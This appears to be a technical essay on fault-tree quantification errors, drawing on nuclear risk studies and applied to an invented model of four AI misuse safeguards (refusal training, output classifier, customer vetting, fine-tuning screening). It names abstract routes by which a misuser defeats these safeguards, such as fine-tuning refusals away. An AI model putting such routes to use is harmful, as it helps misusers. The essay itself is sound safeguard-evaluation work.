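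The min-cut formula is also guaranteed to be an upper bound only for coherent trees. If two cut sets can't occur together, the exact probability is their sum, and the formula subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist. For two mutually exclusive routes with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the exact probability is 0.85, but the formula gives 0.67. This could happen in a misuse tree if the misuser has to commit to one route at the start of a campaign. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer found a small error of this kind, 0.355 instead of 0.360, in a tree where one safeguard matters if a certain component fails and another matters if it works.

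### How much the bound improves on the sum

Collet wrote in 1996 that the min-cut bound is a negligible improvement on the sum. In the same year, Sinnamon and Andrews, in *Fault Tree Analysis and Binary Decision Diagrams*, called the bound the more accurate approximation. Both can be right, because the improvement depends on how likely the failures are. Scaling all four failure probabilities in the example up or down together gives:

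| Failure probabilities | Exact | Sum too high by | Bound too high by | Share of the sum's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 81% | 18% | 78% |
| Halved | 0.235 | 29% | 16% | 44% |
| Divided by 10 | 0.0116 | 4.7% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Divided by 100 | 0.00012 | 0.45% | 0.44% | 0.9% |

Collet's remark fits the bottom two rows but not the top one, where the bound replaces an impossible probability with one that is 18 percent too high.

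The pattern is easier to see in a simpler tree that Yue and colleagues consider, in which three components each fail with probability p and the failure of any two causes the top event. The sum is 3p², the exact value is 3p² − 2p³, and the bound is 3p² − 3p⁴ + p⁶. The sum is too high by 2p³, and the bound removes only about 3p⁴ of that error, which is 1.5 percent of it at p = 0.01. At p = 0.9, the sum is 2.43, the bound is 0.993, and the exact value is 0.972.

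However, the bound can be only slightly better than the sum even when basic events are likely. In the earlier example of one rare event with probability 0.01 and ten others with probability 0.9, the sum is 0.09, the bound is 0.086 and the exact value is 0.01. The cut sets almost always occur together, but each has a probability of only 0.009, and the bound subtracts overlaps of 0.009 × 0.009. The bound can be lower than the sum by at most half the square of the sum, which is 0.004 here, so it makes a large difference only when the sum is large.

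A long list of cut sets can have a large total even when no single failure is likely. Yue and colleagues tested the methods on simulated grid outages, drawing the failure rates and durations at random. No outage had a probability above 0.1. The researchers then calculated the chance that at least one combination from a list would occur:

| Combinations on the list | Sum | Min-cut upper bound | Exact |
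|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.409 | 0.341 | 0.335 |
| 1,000 | 1.046 | 0.655 | 0.610 |
| 1,250 | 1.384 | 0.756 | 0.710 |

In the last two rows, the sum is 71 and 95 percent too high, while the bound is about 7 percent too high. The lists contained dozens of single outages, each enough to cause a problem, and their probabilities alone can add up to more than one. Limiting each basic event's probability to 0.1 therefore does not keep the sum below one if the list is long.

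Epstein and Rauzy (2005) wrote in *Can we trust PRA?* that almost all tools for event trees used minimal cut sets and the rare-event approximation. Weglian (2026) uses the min-cut bound in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial for nuclear analysts. He writes that its double counting is very small when failure probabilities are below 0.001, but may be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. In the example, R and C have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and each appears in two of the three cut sets.

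### Whether an overestimate is safe

The usual defence of both approximations is that they err on the side of caution. That defence works when the analyst only has to show that a risk is below a limit. Suppose the company will launch its product only if the probability of the top event is below 0.8. The bound of 0.789 is enough to show that the product meets this limit, because the true value can't be higher. If the limit were 0.7, the product would be rejected based on the bound, even though the true value is 0.67. The company might then delay the launch or pay for safeguards it didn't need, but it would not accept more risk than it intended. The sum of 1.21 is useless for this purpose because it is above any limit the company could set.

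Even here, the result is sure to be cautious only if the list of cut sets is complete. Weglian points out that programs leave out some cut sets of complicated trees, and that an analyst can't tell when the total for the rest passes the true probability. An analyst may also overlook a route. If the company forgot about fine-tuning, its list would contain only RC and RV, and the min-cut upper bound would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.648, which is below the true probability of 0.67.

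The defence fails when the company has to choose between improvements. Suppose it can afford to halve the failure probability of either the fine-tuning screening (F, from 0.8 to 0.4) or the customer vetting (V, from 0.4 to 0.2):

| Option | Sum | Min-cut upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.21 | 0.789 | 0.67 |
| Halve the failure probability of F | 1.01 | 0.718 | 0.65 |
| Halve the failure probability of V | 1.03 | 0.729 | 0.58 |

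Better vetting is the right choice because it lowers the probability of harm by 0.09, compared with 0.02 for better screening. But both approximations favour screening, so a company that relied on either would spend its money on that and end up with a more dangerous product than if it had improved vetting, even though every figure it used was an overestimate.

FC has a probability of 0.40, but when F and C fail, R has usually failed too, so the misuser can succeed through RC anyway. FC occurs without any other cut set in only 4 percent of campaigns, compared with 18 percent for RV. Better screening therefore closes a route that the misuser seldom needs. If all four failure probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the overlaps would be negligible and screening would be the better choice by a small margin.

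Capping the sums at one does not help, because all three options would then have a probability of one. Bäckström and colleagues describe the same problem in nuclear models of strong earthquakes, where analysts sometimes assume that the reactor core is certain to be damaged. They write that this assumption prevents a meaningful comparison of safety measures, although they accept that precision matters little for the total when the true probability is 0.8 or more, since an estimate of one is then at most 25 percent too high.

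Comparisons between whole systems have a similar problem, because the overestimate differs from one system to another. If a second product has a single route to harm, with probability 0.7, its min-cut bound is exactly 0.7. It would look safer than the four-safeguard product, whose bound is 0.789, although it is slightly more dangerous. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer warn that uneven overestimates make some risks look more important than they are. In their model of a Swiss nuclear plant, a more exact calculation reduced the estimated risk from earthquakes by 43 percent and the risk from ordinary operating disturbances by about 5 percent.

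## How large were the errors in nuclear models with likely failures?

Nuclear analysts also deal with likely failures, especially when they model strong earthquakes. Several teams have compared the usual approximations with more exact calculations for whole plants. The approximations overstated the total probability of an accident by anywhere from 1 percent to a factor of more than thirty, depending on the method and the strength of the earthquake.

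### Why strong earthquakes are the closest case

Earthquake analysts group earthquakes by the strength of the shaking, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity. For each group they calculate the probability of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel, if such an earthquake happens. The failure probabilities in the fault tree rise with the strength of the shaking. In *Insights gained from applying negate-down during quantification for seismic probabilistic safety assessment* (Kim and Kim, 2022), for example, a plant's connection to the electricity grid has a failure probability of 0.5 at 0.3 g and close to 0.9 at 0.6 g.

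The invented probability for refusal training is also 0.9 and is conditional in the same way, because it applies once a misuser has started a campaign. Bäckström and colleagues add that under strong shaking, most events in the cut sets have high probabilities, and the same events appear in many cut sets. R and C in the example have both properties.

The comparison is limited because an AI may look for the weakest safeguard or try again with another method, which an earthquake can't do. A plant's total risk also includes many accidents that require rare failures, so the percentage error in the total is smaller than the error for earthquakes alone. The four-safeguard example has no such reduction because every safeguard in it fails often.

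Han, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of various methods to quantify a fault tree for Seismic PSA*, measured how the error grows with the shaking. Their reference values come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws random failures, here 100,000 times, and counts how often core damage follows. Analysts call each path through an event tree a sequence. They can apply the min-cut upper bound to each sequence and add the results, or apply it once to the whole list of cut sets. The table gives each result as a multiple of the simulated value:

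| Ground acceleration | Sum of cut sets | Min-cut bound for each sequence, then added | Min-cut bound for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 g | 1.46 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 g | 4.16 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 g | 14.17 | 5.83 | 1.08 |
| 1.1 g | 32.70 | 8.31 | 1.01 |
| All groups | 9.64 | 3.88 | 1.20 |

Han and colleagues swap the totals of 9.64 and 3.88 in their text, but the table must be right because the plain sum can't be lower than the bound.

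The bound for the whole list is accurate at both ends and 40 percent too high in the middle. At 1.1 g it can't be much too high, because core damage is nearly certain and the bound can't exceed one. The ratios also allow a rough estimate of the true probabilities. If the cut-set probabilities add up to S, the min-cut bound is at least 1 − e^(−S). If both methods used the same cut sets, the sum can be 32.7 times too high while the bound is 1.01 times too high only if the true probability is about 0.99, which makes the sum about 32. The same reasoning gives a true probability of roughly 0.7 at 0.7 g, close to the 0.67 in the four-safeguard example.

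### What happens to the safeguards that hold

The bound is much worse when analysts apply it to each sequence, because of the success branches. Two sequences in an event tree can't both occur, since they differ on whether some safeguard held. Analysts can therefore add their probabilities, but only if each one includes the probability that its successful safeguards held.

The four-safeguard example has three sequences that lead to harm:

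| Sequence | Exact probability | With successes set to one |
|---|---|---|
| R and C fail | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| R and V fail, C holds | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.36 |
| F and C fail, R holds | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.67 | 1.21 |

Setting the success probabilities to one turns the sequences back into plain cut sets, so the total is 1.21 again. The error varies widely between sequences. In the fine-tuning sequence, the model's refusals hold up against prompts and the misuser has to train them away. The approximation makes this sequence look almost as common as the one where R and C fail, but it is eleven times rarer.

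Including the successes is easy with four safeguards, but in a nuclear model each branch of the event tree may represent a system with hundreds of components. The system works only if none of its own cut sets occurs, and writing this condition into every cut set can make the list too long to compute. Most programs instead use the delete-term approximation, which removes impossible combinations and otherwise ignores the successes.

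Knudsen, Smith and Calley (2022), in *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models*, work through a small example of a sequence in which two systems fail and a third works. Four combinations of basic events would make the two systems fail: CF, CDG, BEF and BDEG (these letters are unrelated to the four safeguards). The third system would fail if A failed, if C failed, or if B and D both failed. The program therefore deletes CF and CDG, which contain C, and BDEG, which contains B and D, leaving only BEF.

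The deletions are correct because those three combinations contradict the sequence. But BEF produces the sequence only if A, C and D succeed, and the program has dropped that condition. If every event has a failure probability of 0.3, BEF alone has probability 0.027. Including the three successes reduces the probability to 0.027 × 0.7³ = 0.0093, about a third as much. For the whole event tree, Knudsen and colleagues get 0.944 with the delete-term approximation and 0.710 with an exact calculation.

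They also get 0.944 if they quantify the remaining cut sets with a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that splits a fault tree into mutually exclusive cases. This makes the result exact for those cut sets, but the cut sets no longer contain the successes.

If a sequence requires one independent safeguard to hold, and that safeguard fails with probability q, leaving its success out of the calculation overstates the sequence's probability by a factor of 1/(1 − q). Park and Jung (2021), in *Probability subtraction method for accurate quantification of seismic multi-unit probabilistic safety assessment*, tabulate such a case, with errors of 1, 11, 100 and 900 percent for failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

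An analyst can sometimes get the right total even when the cut sets leave out successes. If the company combines RC, RV and FC exactly as one list, the result is 0.67. Dropping "C holds" from the vetting sequence only adds campaigns in which R, V and C all fail. These already belong to the sequence in which R and C fail, so the exact calculation counts them only once. The whole-list column of the earthquake table is much more accurate than the column for separate sequences for the same reason.

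The repair depends on the tree being coherent. Kim and Kim describe an event tree in which core damage occurs only if A works but B and D fail, or if A and C both fail. If the calculation omits the condition that A works, it also counts cases in which A, B and D fail but C works, which the event tree treats as safe. A BDD built from the remaining cut sets then overestimates the total.

### The Leibstadt benchmark

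Zvoncek and Nusbaumer compared two ways of quantifying the full risk model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland, where they work. The usual calculation applied the min-cut bound with success probabilities set to one. The newer one used a BDD and estimated the probability of each success. The frequencies below are core damage events per million years of full-power operation. They describe these frequencies as indicative only, but the percentage reductions are the ones they observed.

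| Cause | Usual calculation | Newer calculation | Reduction | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.975 | 0.554 | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| Winds | 0.161 | 0.137 | 14.9% | 10.4% | 12.8% |
| Loss of coolant | 0.139 | 0.132 | 5.2% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Transients (operating disturbances) | 0.119 | 0.113 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| Fires | 0.049 | 0.040 | 17.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
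| All causes, including smaller ones | 1.55 | 1.03 | 33.5% | | |

The separate causes in the newer calculation add up to 1.07, not 1.03, and earthquakes account for 51.8 percent of that larger sum. They would account for 53.8 percent of 1.03.

The estimates for coolant losses and transients changed little because these events mostly involve random component failures with very low probabilities. Earthquakes remain the largest cause in both the usual calculation and the newer one. The relative importance of earthquakes and winds changes more when the reactor is shut down. Earthquakes are then almost twice as important as winds in the usual calculation, but about equal to them in the newer one (0.071 and 0.069 events per million years).

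Some failures were also likely without an earthquake. The estimated risk from fires during shutdown fell by 65.8 percent. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer traced this to an important safety system that was often out of service for planned maintenance, and to some likely human errors. A misuse tree may have similar entries, such as a classifier that the company switches off for certain customers.

The newer figures are approximate. Because of memory limits, the program used the min-cut bound for about 5 percent of the cut-set list, or 7 percent for earthquakes. The estimate kept falling as the BDD covered more of the list, so an exact calculation would probably give an even lower figure.

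It is also unclear how much of the 33.5 percent comes from the BDD and how much from the success branches, because both changed at once. For one category of radioactive release, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer changed only the algorithm, which lowered the estimate by 4.7 percent. That result may not be typical of earthquakes.

There is a further doubt about what the program means by the min-cut bound, because in the simple test with five cut sets it reported the exact value, not the formula's 0.3205. The tree in that test consists of one component, C, and two trains (parallel sets of equipment), each with two components that can disable it. If the program first merges each train into a single event with probability 0.36, only two cut sets remain, and the bound is

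1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.36 × 0.36) = 0.30368

The match suggests that the program included the merging step, though Zvoncek and Nusbaumer do not describe one. If it did, the usual calculation for Leibstadt may already have been more accurate than the plain formula, and a program without that step could have a larger error.

### Separating the two errors

Knudsen and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a plant model. They first replaced the min-cut bound with a BDD, then added the missing success probabilities. The results, again in core damage events per million years, were:

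| Cause | Min-cut bound | BDD | BDD with success probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, six groups | 8.28 | 5.23 | 4.03 |
| Loss of grid power, four kinds | 0.633 | 0.606 | 0.600 |

For earthquakes, the BDD lowered the estimate by 37 percent, and the success probabilities lowered what remained by another 23 percent. For losses of grid power, the reductions were 4 percent and 1 percent. Knudsen and colleagues conclude that a gain of 1 percent is not worth the effort, and that this is why the usual approach has worked so well.

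The 23 percent figure is less reliable than the 37 percent figure. Nearly all of the 23 percent comes from one group of earthquakes, at 0.87 g, where the estimate fell from 1.71 to 0.586. The estimate hardly changed in the two groups with stronger shaking, even though safeguards fail more often there. Knudsen and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the effect may depend on some detail of how they modelled the 0.87 g group.

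### Accurate totals and inaccurate sequences

The total probability from a fault tree model can be nearly right even when the probabilities of individual accident sequences are badly wrong. *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification* (Han, 2024) compared the usual approximations with a simulation of a billion random draws, using an earthquake model with 3,165 basic events. At about 1.22 g, where several components had failure probabilities above 0.1, the approximations gave one sequence a probability of 0.0104, which is 2.68 times the simulated value of 0.00388. The simulation's standard deviation for this sequence was only 0.08 percent, too small for chance to explain the difference. The total probability of core damage was much closer, at 0.974 compared with 0.964 in the simulation.

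The small error in the total is weak support for the usual approximations, because Han did not use them for most of the total. In both calculations, Han converted the first event tree, which covers the immediate effects of the earthquake, to a BDD. Three sequences from that tree have a combined probability of 0.953. Han applied the approximations only to the remaining sequences, which add up to 0.0217 instead of 0.0117, an overestimate of 85 percent.

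The largest ratio in the study, 4.77, is for a sequence with a simulated probability of about 3 in 100 million. The standard deviation is 61 percent of that estimate, so the simulation can't establish the ratio precisely. Han's improved method gives almost the same probability as the simulation, which makes a large error plausible but does not confirm its size.

At half the ground acceleration, the components had failure probabilities of around 0.04 or less. The estimate for the sequence that had been 2.68 times too high was only 12 percent too high.

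In an earlier comparison, *Comparison of Various Quantification Approaches for Seismic PSA*, Han (2023) applied the delete-term approximation throughout a larger model, including the first event tree, and then used a BDD for up to 3,000 cut sets. A sequence that starts with a small coolant leak came out at 0.0163, twelve times the simulated value of 0.00136, and some rarer sequences were up to fifteen times too high. Most of the error came from leaving out the successes in the first event tree. When Han converted that tree to a BDD, so that its successes kept their real probabilities, the error for the coolant sequence fell to about 1 percent.

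Even so, the sequences that Han lists add up to 0.846 instead of 0.811, an error of 4 percent. The error is small because two sequences that were correct in both calculations make up most of the total, with a combined probability of 0.806.

The total can also go badly wrong. Park and Jung modelled a site with three reactors and wanted the probability that at least one of them suffers core damage. They divided the possible outcomes into seven combinations, such as "only the first reactor" or "the first two but not the third". An earthquake of 0.7 g tends to damage several reactors at once, so the first reactor is rarely damaged alone. The delete-term approximation sets the probability that the other two survive to one, which turns this rare outcome into a common one:

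| Outcome after a 0.7 g earthquake | Usual calculation | Park and Jung's more accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first reactor damaged | 0.576 | 0.00155 |
| First two damaged, third intact | 0.573 | 0.468 |
| All three damaged | 0.134 | 0.092 |
| At least one damaged (all seven combinations) | 2.29 | 0.627 |

The first row is about 370 times too high, and the total is far above one. Quantifying the remaining cut sets with a BDD only reduces the total to 2.12. For a loss of grid power at the same site, where most failures were rare, the total was only 5 percent too high. The earthquake model had these large errors even though only 106 of its 9,817 basic events had probabilities above 0.05.

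A company with several products could make the same mistake when estimating how often a misuser breaks exactly one of them. If the products share the same refusal training, a method that works on one will often work on the others, so the probability that the others hold is far from one.

Large errors in individual sequences also occur outside earthquake models of a few Korean plants. *Can We Trust PSA?* describes an early comparison of the cut-set method with exact BDD results for 181 sequences from a large nuclear model. The cut-set method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases, but the paper cautions against drawing definitive conclusions from one model.

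### When the result is too low

The natural remedy for the missing successes is to put their probabilities back into the cut sets. If the analyst then keeps using the min-cut bound, the result can fall below the true probability. The three sequences in the four-safeguard example have exact probabilities of 0.45, 0.18 and 0.04, and the min-cut formula combines them to

1 − 0.55 × 0.82 × 0.96 = 0.567

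The true value is 0.67, so the supposed upper bound is 15 percent too low, because the formula again subtracts overlaps that don't exist. A company that launches only if the probability of harm is below 0.6 would wrongly go ahead.

The same cause explains the small error that Zvoncek and Nusbaumer found in a simple tree, where the result was 0.35488 instead of 0.36. With successes set to one, the min-cut formula gave 0.3856 for that tree, which is too high. They call the low result undesirable and report that the next version of the program would stop including individual successes of this kind by default, which would make the result too high again.

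The direction of the error can also change with the failure probabilities. Kim and Kim give an example in which one sequence requires at least one of two components, K and L, to work. A program has to split this into two cut sets, one in which K works and one in which L works. Usually both work, so the cut sets overlap heavily, which pushes the estimate up. The formula also subtracts overlaps between sequences that don't exist, which pushes the estimate down. When K and L each fail with probability 0.1, the min-cut formula gives a core damage frequency of 0.0443 a year, slightly above the exact 0.0439. When they each fail with probability 0.2, the exact value rises to 0.0456, but the formula gives only 0.0446 (Kim and Kim print 0.0443), which is too low.

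Han's 2024 method avoids this problem by adding the cut sets' probabilities instead of using the min-cut formula. For the four-safeguard example, that gives 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. Addition is exact when the analyst has written the sequences so that no two can occur together, although it was the worst choice for overlapping cut sets.

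## Why does risk achievement worth stop telling safeguards apart?

Analysts often rank safeguards by risk achievement worth (RAW), which is the risk with a safeguard failed divided by the risk now. In the four-safeguard example, every RAW lies between 1.01 and 1.46, even with exact arithmetic. Adding up cut set probabilities instead gives some impossible values.

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC, defined RAW as a ratio:

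RAW = P(top event if the safeguard has certainly failed) / P(top event now)

Risk achievement worth was designed for deciding which parts of a plant most need maintenance and reliability checks. Risk reduction worth (RRW), defined alongside it for choosing improvements, divides the present risk by what the risk would be if the safeguard never failed.

If the output classifier C has certainly failed, the misuser gets the harmful help unless both R and F hold. The probability of harm is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and dividing by the present 0.67 gives a RAW of 1.46. The same calculation for all four safeguards gives:

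| Safeguard | Failure probability | Probability of harm if it has failed | RAW | RAW with all failure probabilities divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 75 |
| C, output classifier | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 141 |
| V, customer vetting | 0.4 | 0.94 | 1.40 | 75 |
| F, screening of fine-tuning data | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 42 |

When failures are rare, the highest RAW is 3.4 times the lowest. With the original probabilities it is only 1.4 times the lowest.

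### How high RAW can go

RAW can't exceed 1/P(top), because the probability in the numerator is at most one. In the example, this limits every safeguard's RAW to 1/0.67 = 1.49.

RAW can't exceed 1/q either, where q is the safeguard's own failure probability. The present probability of harm, P(top), includes the campaigns in which the safeguard fails, which contribute q × P(top if failed). P(top) is at least this large, so RAW, the ratio of P(top if failed) to P(top), is at most 1/q. Vrbanić, Bašić and Samanta (2018) derive this ceiling in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* and conclude that "Non-reliable components cannot have huge RAW". In their example, a component fails with probability 0.1, so its RAW can approach 10 but never exceed it.

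RAW can reach either ceiling, as Borgonovo and Smith show in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*. If a component's failure alone causes the top event, its RAW is 1/P(top). If the top event requires every component to fail, each component's RAW is 1/q.

The lower of the two ceilings limits each safeguard's risk achievement worth. That ceiling is 1.11 for R and 1.25 for F, because both fail more often than the misuser succeeds. It is 1.49 for C and V.

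Nuclear companies often treat a component as important to safety if its RAW is above 2. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A component's RAW can exceed 2 only if q and P(top) are both below 0.5. In the example P(top) is 0.67, so no safeguard can reach the threshold, not even V, which fails less than half the time. An AI company that used this threshold would class all four safeguards as unimportant, although losing the classifier would make harm almost certain.

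Scaling the failure probabilities shows how quickly the room disappears:

| Failure probabilities | P(top) | R | C | V | F | Safeguards with RAW above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 0.00012 | 75 | 141 | 75 | 42 | 4 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.0116 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Halved | 0.235 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 2.15 | 1.35 | 2 |
| Original | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 0 |

The routes to harm are the same in every row. Here, whether a safeguard passes the threshold depends more on how often safeguards fail in general than on what that safeguard does.

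RAW can also fail to distinguish components whose failures are rare. Laitonen and Niemelä's *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* describes a line with a pipe, a valve and a pump, any of which can stop the flow by failing. The pipe fails with probability 0.00001, the valve with 0.0001 and the pump with 0.01, but all three have a RAW of 98.9, which is the maximum possible value, 1/P(top). When harm is already likely, that maximum is close to one, so RAW values have little room to differ.

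### What it costs to lose a weak safeguard

The present probability of harm is a weighted average of two cases, one in which the safeguard has failed and one in which it is perfect:

P(top) = q × P(top if failed) + (1 − q) × P(top if perfect)

Subtracting both sides from P(top if failed) leaves

P(top if failed) − P(top) = (1 − q) × [P(top if failed) − P(top if perfect)]

The expression in square brackets is the Birnbaum importance, the full difference that the safeguard makes between never working and always working. Dividing by P(top) gives

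RAW − 1 = Birnbaum importance × (1 − q) / P(top)

*Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis* (Contini and Matuzas, 2010) gives the same formula for coherent trees. For refusal training, the Birnbaum importance is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, so the formula gives 0.30 × 0.1 / 0.67 = 0.045.

The factor of 0.1 makes the result small. Refusal training already fails in nine campaigns out of ten, so losing it altogether would affect only the tenth, and the probability of harm would rise from 0.67 to 0.70. RAW is low because it correctly measures this small increase.

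Changing only R's failure probability, while leaving the other three safeguards as they are, separates this effect from the rest:

| Failure probability of R | P(top) now | P(top) if R has failed | RAW of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0.403 | 0.70 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.697 | 0.70 | 1.004 |

R's Birnbaum importance is 0.30 in every row because it depends only on the other safeguards. RAW falls because losing R removes less protection when R is already likely to fail. Even in the first row, where refusals almost never fail, RAW is only 1.74. The misuser can still succeed through fine-tuning with probability 0.40 when refusals work, so losing R less than doubles the risk.

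Vrbanić and colleagues also write RAW in a form that makes the ceiling of 1/q easier to picture. By Bayes' theorem, RAW equals the share of harmful campaigns in which the safeguard failed, divided by the share of all campaigns in which it failed. In the example, refusal training fails in 900 of 1,000 campaigns. Harm occurs in 670 campaigns, and refusal training fails in 630 of those, or 94 percent. Dividing that by its overall failure rate of 90 percent gives a RAW of 1.04. The classifier fails in 73 percent of harmful campaigns and 50 percent of all campaigns, which gives 1.46. If a safeguard fails in nearly every campaign, its failure can't be much more common among the harmful ones.

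A RAW near one can therefore mean either that a safeguard does little or that it fails most of the time. Screening of fine-tuning data has a Birnbaum importance of only 0.05, because misusers who get past it usually have another route or would be stopped anyway. Refusal training's is six times as large. Making refusal training perfect would lower the probability of harm to 0.40, while making screening perfect would lower it only to 0.63. Yet their RAWs are nearly the same, at 1.04 for refusal training and 1.01 for screening.

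### Why improvements can raise RAW

Nuclear analysts sometimes read a high RAW as a warning. Vrbanić and colleagues argue that it may mean a design relies too heavily on a single safeguard. In their simplest example, a facility has one safeguard that fails with probability 0.1. Halving that probability halves the risk but doubles the safeguard's RAW, from 10 to 20. If the facility instead adds a backup that fails half the time, the risk also halves, but the original safeguard's RAW stays at 10. They consider the facility with the backup better balanced.

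Laitonen and Niemelä find a much larger change when they add a second pump and valve to their system. The system's failure probability falls from 0.0101 to 0.0000211, and the RAW of the pipe, which both pumps share, rises from 98.9 to 47,400. The pipe itself is unchanged, but it is now the weak point of a much more reliable system.

In the four-safeguard example, all the RAWs are low because the product is already unsafe. In a nuclear plant with a low probability of core damage, low RAWs would be reassuring. If the company let its refusal training deteriorate until its failure probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9, R's RAW would fall from 1.27 to 1.04, and the design would look less dependent on refusal training. An analyst should therefore check P(top) before taking a set of low RAWs as evidence of a balanced design.

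### Subtraction and rounding

The 1983 report also defines RAW as a difference, P(top if failed) − P(top). In the example, the differences are 0.31 for C, 0.27 for V, 0.03 for R and 0.01 for F. The difference always ranks safeguards in the same order as the ratio, because the ratio divides each safeguard's P(top if failed) by the same P(top).

The difference is somewhat easier to interpret when harm is likely. The classifier's RAW is only 1.46, but the increase of 0.31 in the probability of harm is nearly all of the 0.33 that remains before harm is certain. Without the classifier, the chance that the misuser gets nothing would fall from 0.33 to 0.02.

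However, subtracting does not help with refusal training. The difference equals the Birnbaum importance times 1 − q, so it can't exceed 0.1 in any tree for a safeguard that fails with probability 0.9. As R's failure probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the difference shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03 to 0.003.

Strictly speaking, no information has disappeared from the ratio. Vrbanić and colleagues show that an analyst who knows q can calculate RRW from RAW:

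RRW = (1 − q) / (1 − q × RAW)

For refusal training, the unrounded RAW of 1.0448 gives an RRW of 1.675, which matches the direct calculation, 0.67/0.40. If a program rounds the RAW to 1.04, the formula gives 1.56. If it rounds to 1.0, the formula gives 1.00, which would mean that improving refusal training could not reduce the risk. With all failure probabilities divided by 100, rounding R's RAW from 74.5 to 75 changes its RRW by only about 1 percent. When a safeguard often fails, the useful information in its RAW is in the second and third decimal places, so a small calculation error can erase it.

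### Counting harm per year

Nuclear risk models usually express the result as a frequency, such as core damage events per year. If the same kind of attack starts every route to harm, using a frequency doesn't give risk achievement worth more room to vary, even when the frequency is tiny and the ceiling of 1/P(top) looks high.

Suppose the company expects one determined misuser every hundred years. Harm then occurs 0.0067 times a year, or 0.0070 times without refusal training. With twenty such misusers a year, the figures are 13.4 and 14.0. The ratio is 1.04 in both cases, because the number of attacks multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The ceiling also stays at 1.49, because it depends on the probability of harm given an attack. An analyst who calculated it from the annual figure of 0.0067 would wrongly get 149.

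RAW doesn't apply to the attack itself in the same way. Vrbanić and colleagues explain that RAW is in principle undefined for the events that start an accident, because these have frequencies rather than probabilities. Setting a frequency to one would mean one attack per year, or one per month if the analyst counted by the month.

The frequencies do matter if there are different kinds of attacker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for each determined misuser there are 99 casual ones, against whom every safeguard fails a hundred times less often. Per 100 campaigns, we would expect 0.67 harmful campaigns from the determined misuser and 0.012 from all the casual misusers together. Losing refusal training would raise the total from 0.68 to 1.59, which gives R a RAW of 2.33. The other values become 3.89 for C, 2.69 for V and 1.73 for F.

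RAW distinguishes the safeguards again, and three of them pass the threshold of 2, because refusal training still stops almost all the casual misusers. These misusers cause less than 2 percent of the harm now, but would account for about 97 percent of the increase if R disappeared. An analyst who includes everyone in one tree will therefore get larger RAWs, but they mostly measure protection against casual misusers and give little information about the determined one.

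### Impossible values from summed cut sets

All the RAWs so far come from exact probabilities. Estimating them by summing cut set probabilities creates a further problem, because the rare-event approximation assumes that failures are improbable, and calculating RAW means setting the probability of one failure to 1.

Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, shows this with a component that has three failure modes, each of which can make the system fail on its own. The approximate failure probability is X₁ + X₂ + X₃. If the first failure has occurred, the system has failed, so the correct probability is 1, but putting X₁ = 1 into the sum gives 1 + X₂ + X₃. The excess is small if the other two failures are rare. Borgonovo notes that standard risk-analysis software substitutes 1 into the sum in this way, although the analyst should solve the model again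 with the failure set to "true".

In the four-safeguard example, setting C's failure probability to one turns RC + RV + FC into

0.9 + 0.36 + 0.8 = 2.06

Dividing by the original sum of 1.21 gives C a RAW of 1.70. The exact value is 1.46, and no safeguard in this tree can have a RAW above 1.49.

Some of the excess comes from a cut set that has become redundant. Once C has failed, a failure of R is enough to cause harm, so the cut set RV adds nothing to R. After setting C's failure to "true", a program can remove such cut sets, a step Laitonen and Niemelä call reminimisation. They warn that programs may skip this step and get a different RAW.

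Removing redundant cut sets brings C down to (0.9 + 0.8) / 1.21 = 1.40, which is closer to the truth. For refusal training it makes the result worse. If R has failed, a failure of either C or V leads to harm, and FC is redundant. The numerator is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the RAW is

0.9 / 1.21 = 0.74

This would mean that the company could reduce the probability of harm by 26 percent by switching off refusal training. A RAW below one is impossible in a coherent tree, because losing a safeguard can never make harm less likely. The error arises because the approximation no longer overestimates the numerator and denominator by the same proportion. The numerator of 0.9 is 29 percent above the exact 0.70, while the denominator of 1.21 is 81 percent above the exact 0.67.

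However, a RAW below one can be correct. Contini and Matuzas show that this happens in non-coherent trees for events that appear only in negated form, meaning that the top event requires them not to occur. The four-safeguard tree contains no such events, so the value of 0.74 there can only come from the approximation.

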